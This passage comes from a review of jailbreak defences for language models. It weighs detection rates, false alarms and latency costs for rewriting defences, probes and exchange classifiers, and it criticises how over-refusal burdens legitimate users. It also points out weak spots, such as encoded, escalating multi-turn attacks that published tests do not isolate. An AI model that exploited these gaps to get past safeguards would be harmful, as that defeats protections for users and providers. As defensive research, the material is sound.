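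The defence also affects harmless users. On a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, although the rewriting may have misled the benchmark's judge. Scores for following instructions hardly changed. Rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and ordinary conversations need 1.5 attempts on average, so a 500-token answer would take about four seconds longer. Researchers who test a model behind D-Judge also need access to the original answers, because the rewriting could mislead their judges too.

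### The cost of false alarms

Most conversations that resemble these attacks are legitimate. Novelists write villains, puzzle fans exchange ciphers, programmers paste encoded data, and security engineers ask increasingly detailed questions for hours. A defence that blocks these conversations makes the model worse for legitimate users, who may move to a model with weaker protection.

A low false alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false, because attacks are rare. If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged conversation is an attack is

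P(attack | alarm) = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

In the Zscaler test, 41.7% of conversations were attacks, and 95.9% of alarms were correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 3% of alarms would be correct at the same recall (92.1%) and false alarm rate (2.8%). A provider with a million conversations would catch 921 attacks and flag about 28,000 harmless conversations. Blocking every flagged conversation would be hard to justify, but sending them to a more accurate second check could be reasonable.

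In Anthropic's production system, a second check kept most flagged exchanges from being refused. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the flagged exchanges. That is still 500 refusals per million queries, though some may be correct. Mistaken refusals may also affect people with scientific questions more than others, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did.

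An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of conversation. Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations that resemble attacks, such as 190 about security testing and 278 long ones, but they report only one false alarm rate, 2.8%, for the whole test. That rate amounts to about 230 false alarms, so the detector could have flagged all 190 security conversations without exceeding it. Developers should report false alarms separately for fiction, code, puzzles and long technical conversations.

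### Tests on disguise and escalation together

Exchange classifiers are the most promising of these defences against combined attacks, because they read the encoded text, the surrounding conversation and the answer. Anthropic's testers could also combine techniques, as real attackers would. But the published results don't separate attacks by whether they used a disguise, escalation or both, so it isn't clear how well the classifiers handle the combination.

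The Zscaler test includes disguised multi-turn attacks, among them 1,003 that use role-play and 111 encoded ones from the dataset by Gibbs and colleagues, but there are no separate scores for them. The detector missed about 460 attacks in total, so it could have missed all 111 encoded ones and still reached a recall of 92.1%.

Sheta and colleagues report separate scores for obfuscation. On 156 human-written conversations with that label, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.79 when judging single messages, close to its 0.81 for all human-written attacks. Its AUC fell to 0.69 when judging seven-message windows. This is the most direct evidence here on disguised multi-turn attacks, but the obfuscation label covers more than encodings, and GradSafe performed too poorly on real conversations to be a practical defence by itself.

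The D-Judge experiments didn't compare the same attack with and without a disguise. The filter by Gibbs and colleagues received encoded requests spread over several turns, but those conversations didn't start with harmless requests and escalate.

A better test would run each defence on the four conditions described earlier for measuring a combined effect, and include harmless conversations in the same format as the attacks in each condition. Suppose a detector catches 95% of encoded, escalating attacks but also flags 90% of encoded conversations in which a user and a model solve a puzzle. It has mostly learned to detect the encoding, so the 95% detection rate would be little evidence that it can recognise a harmful request.
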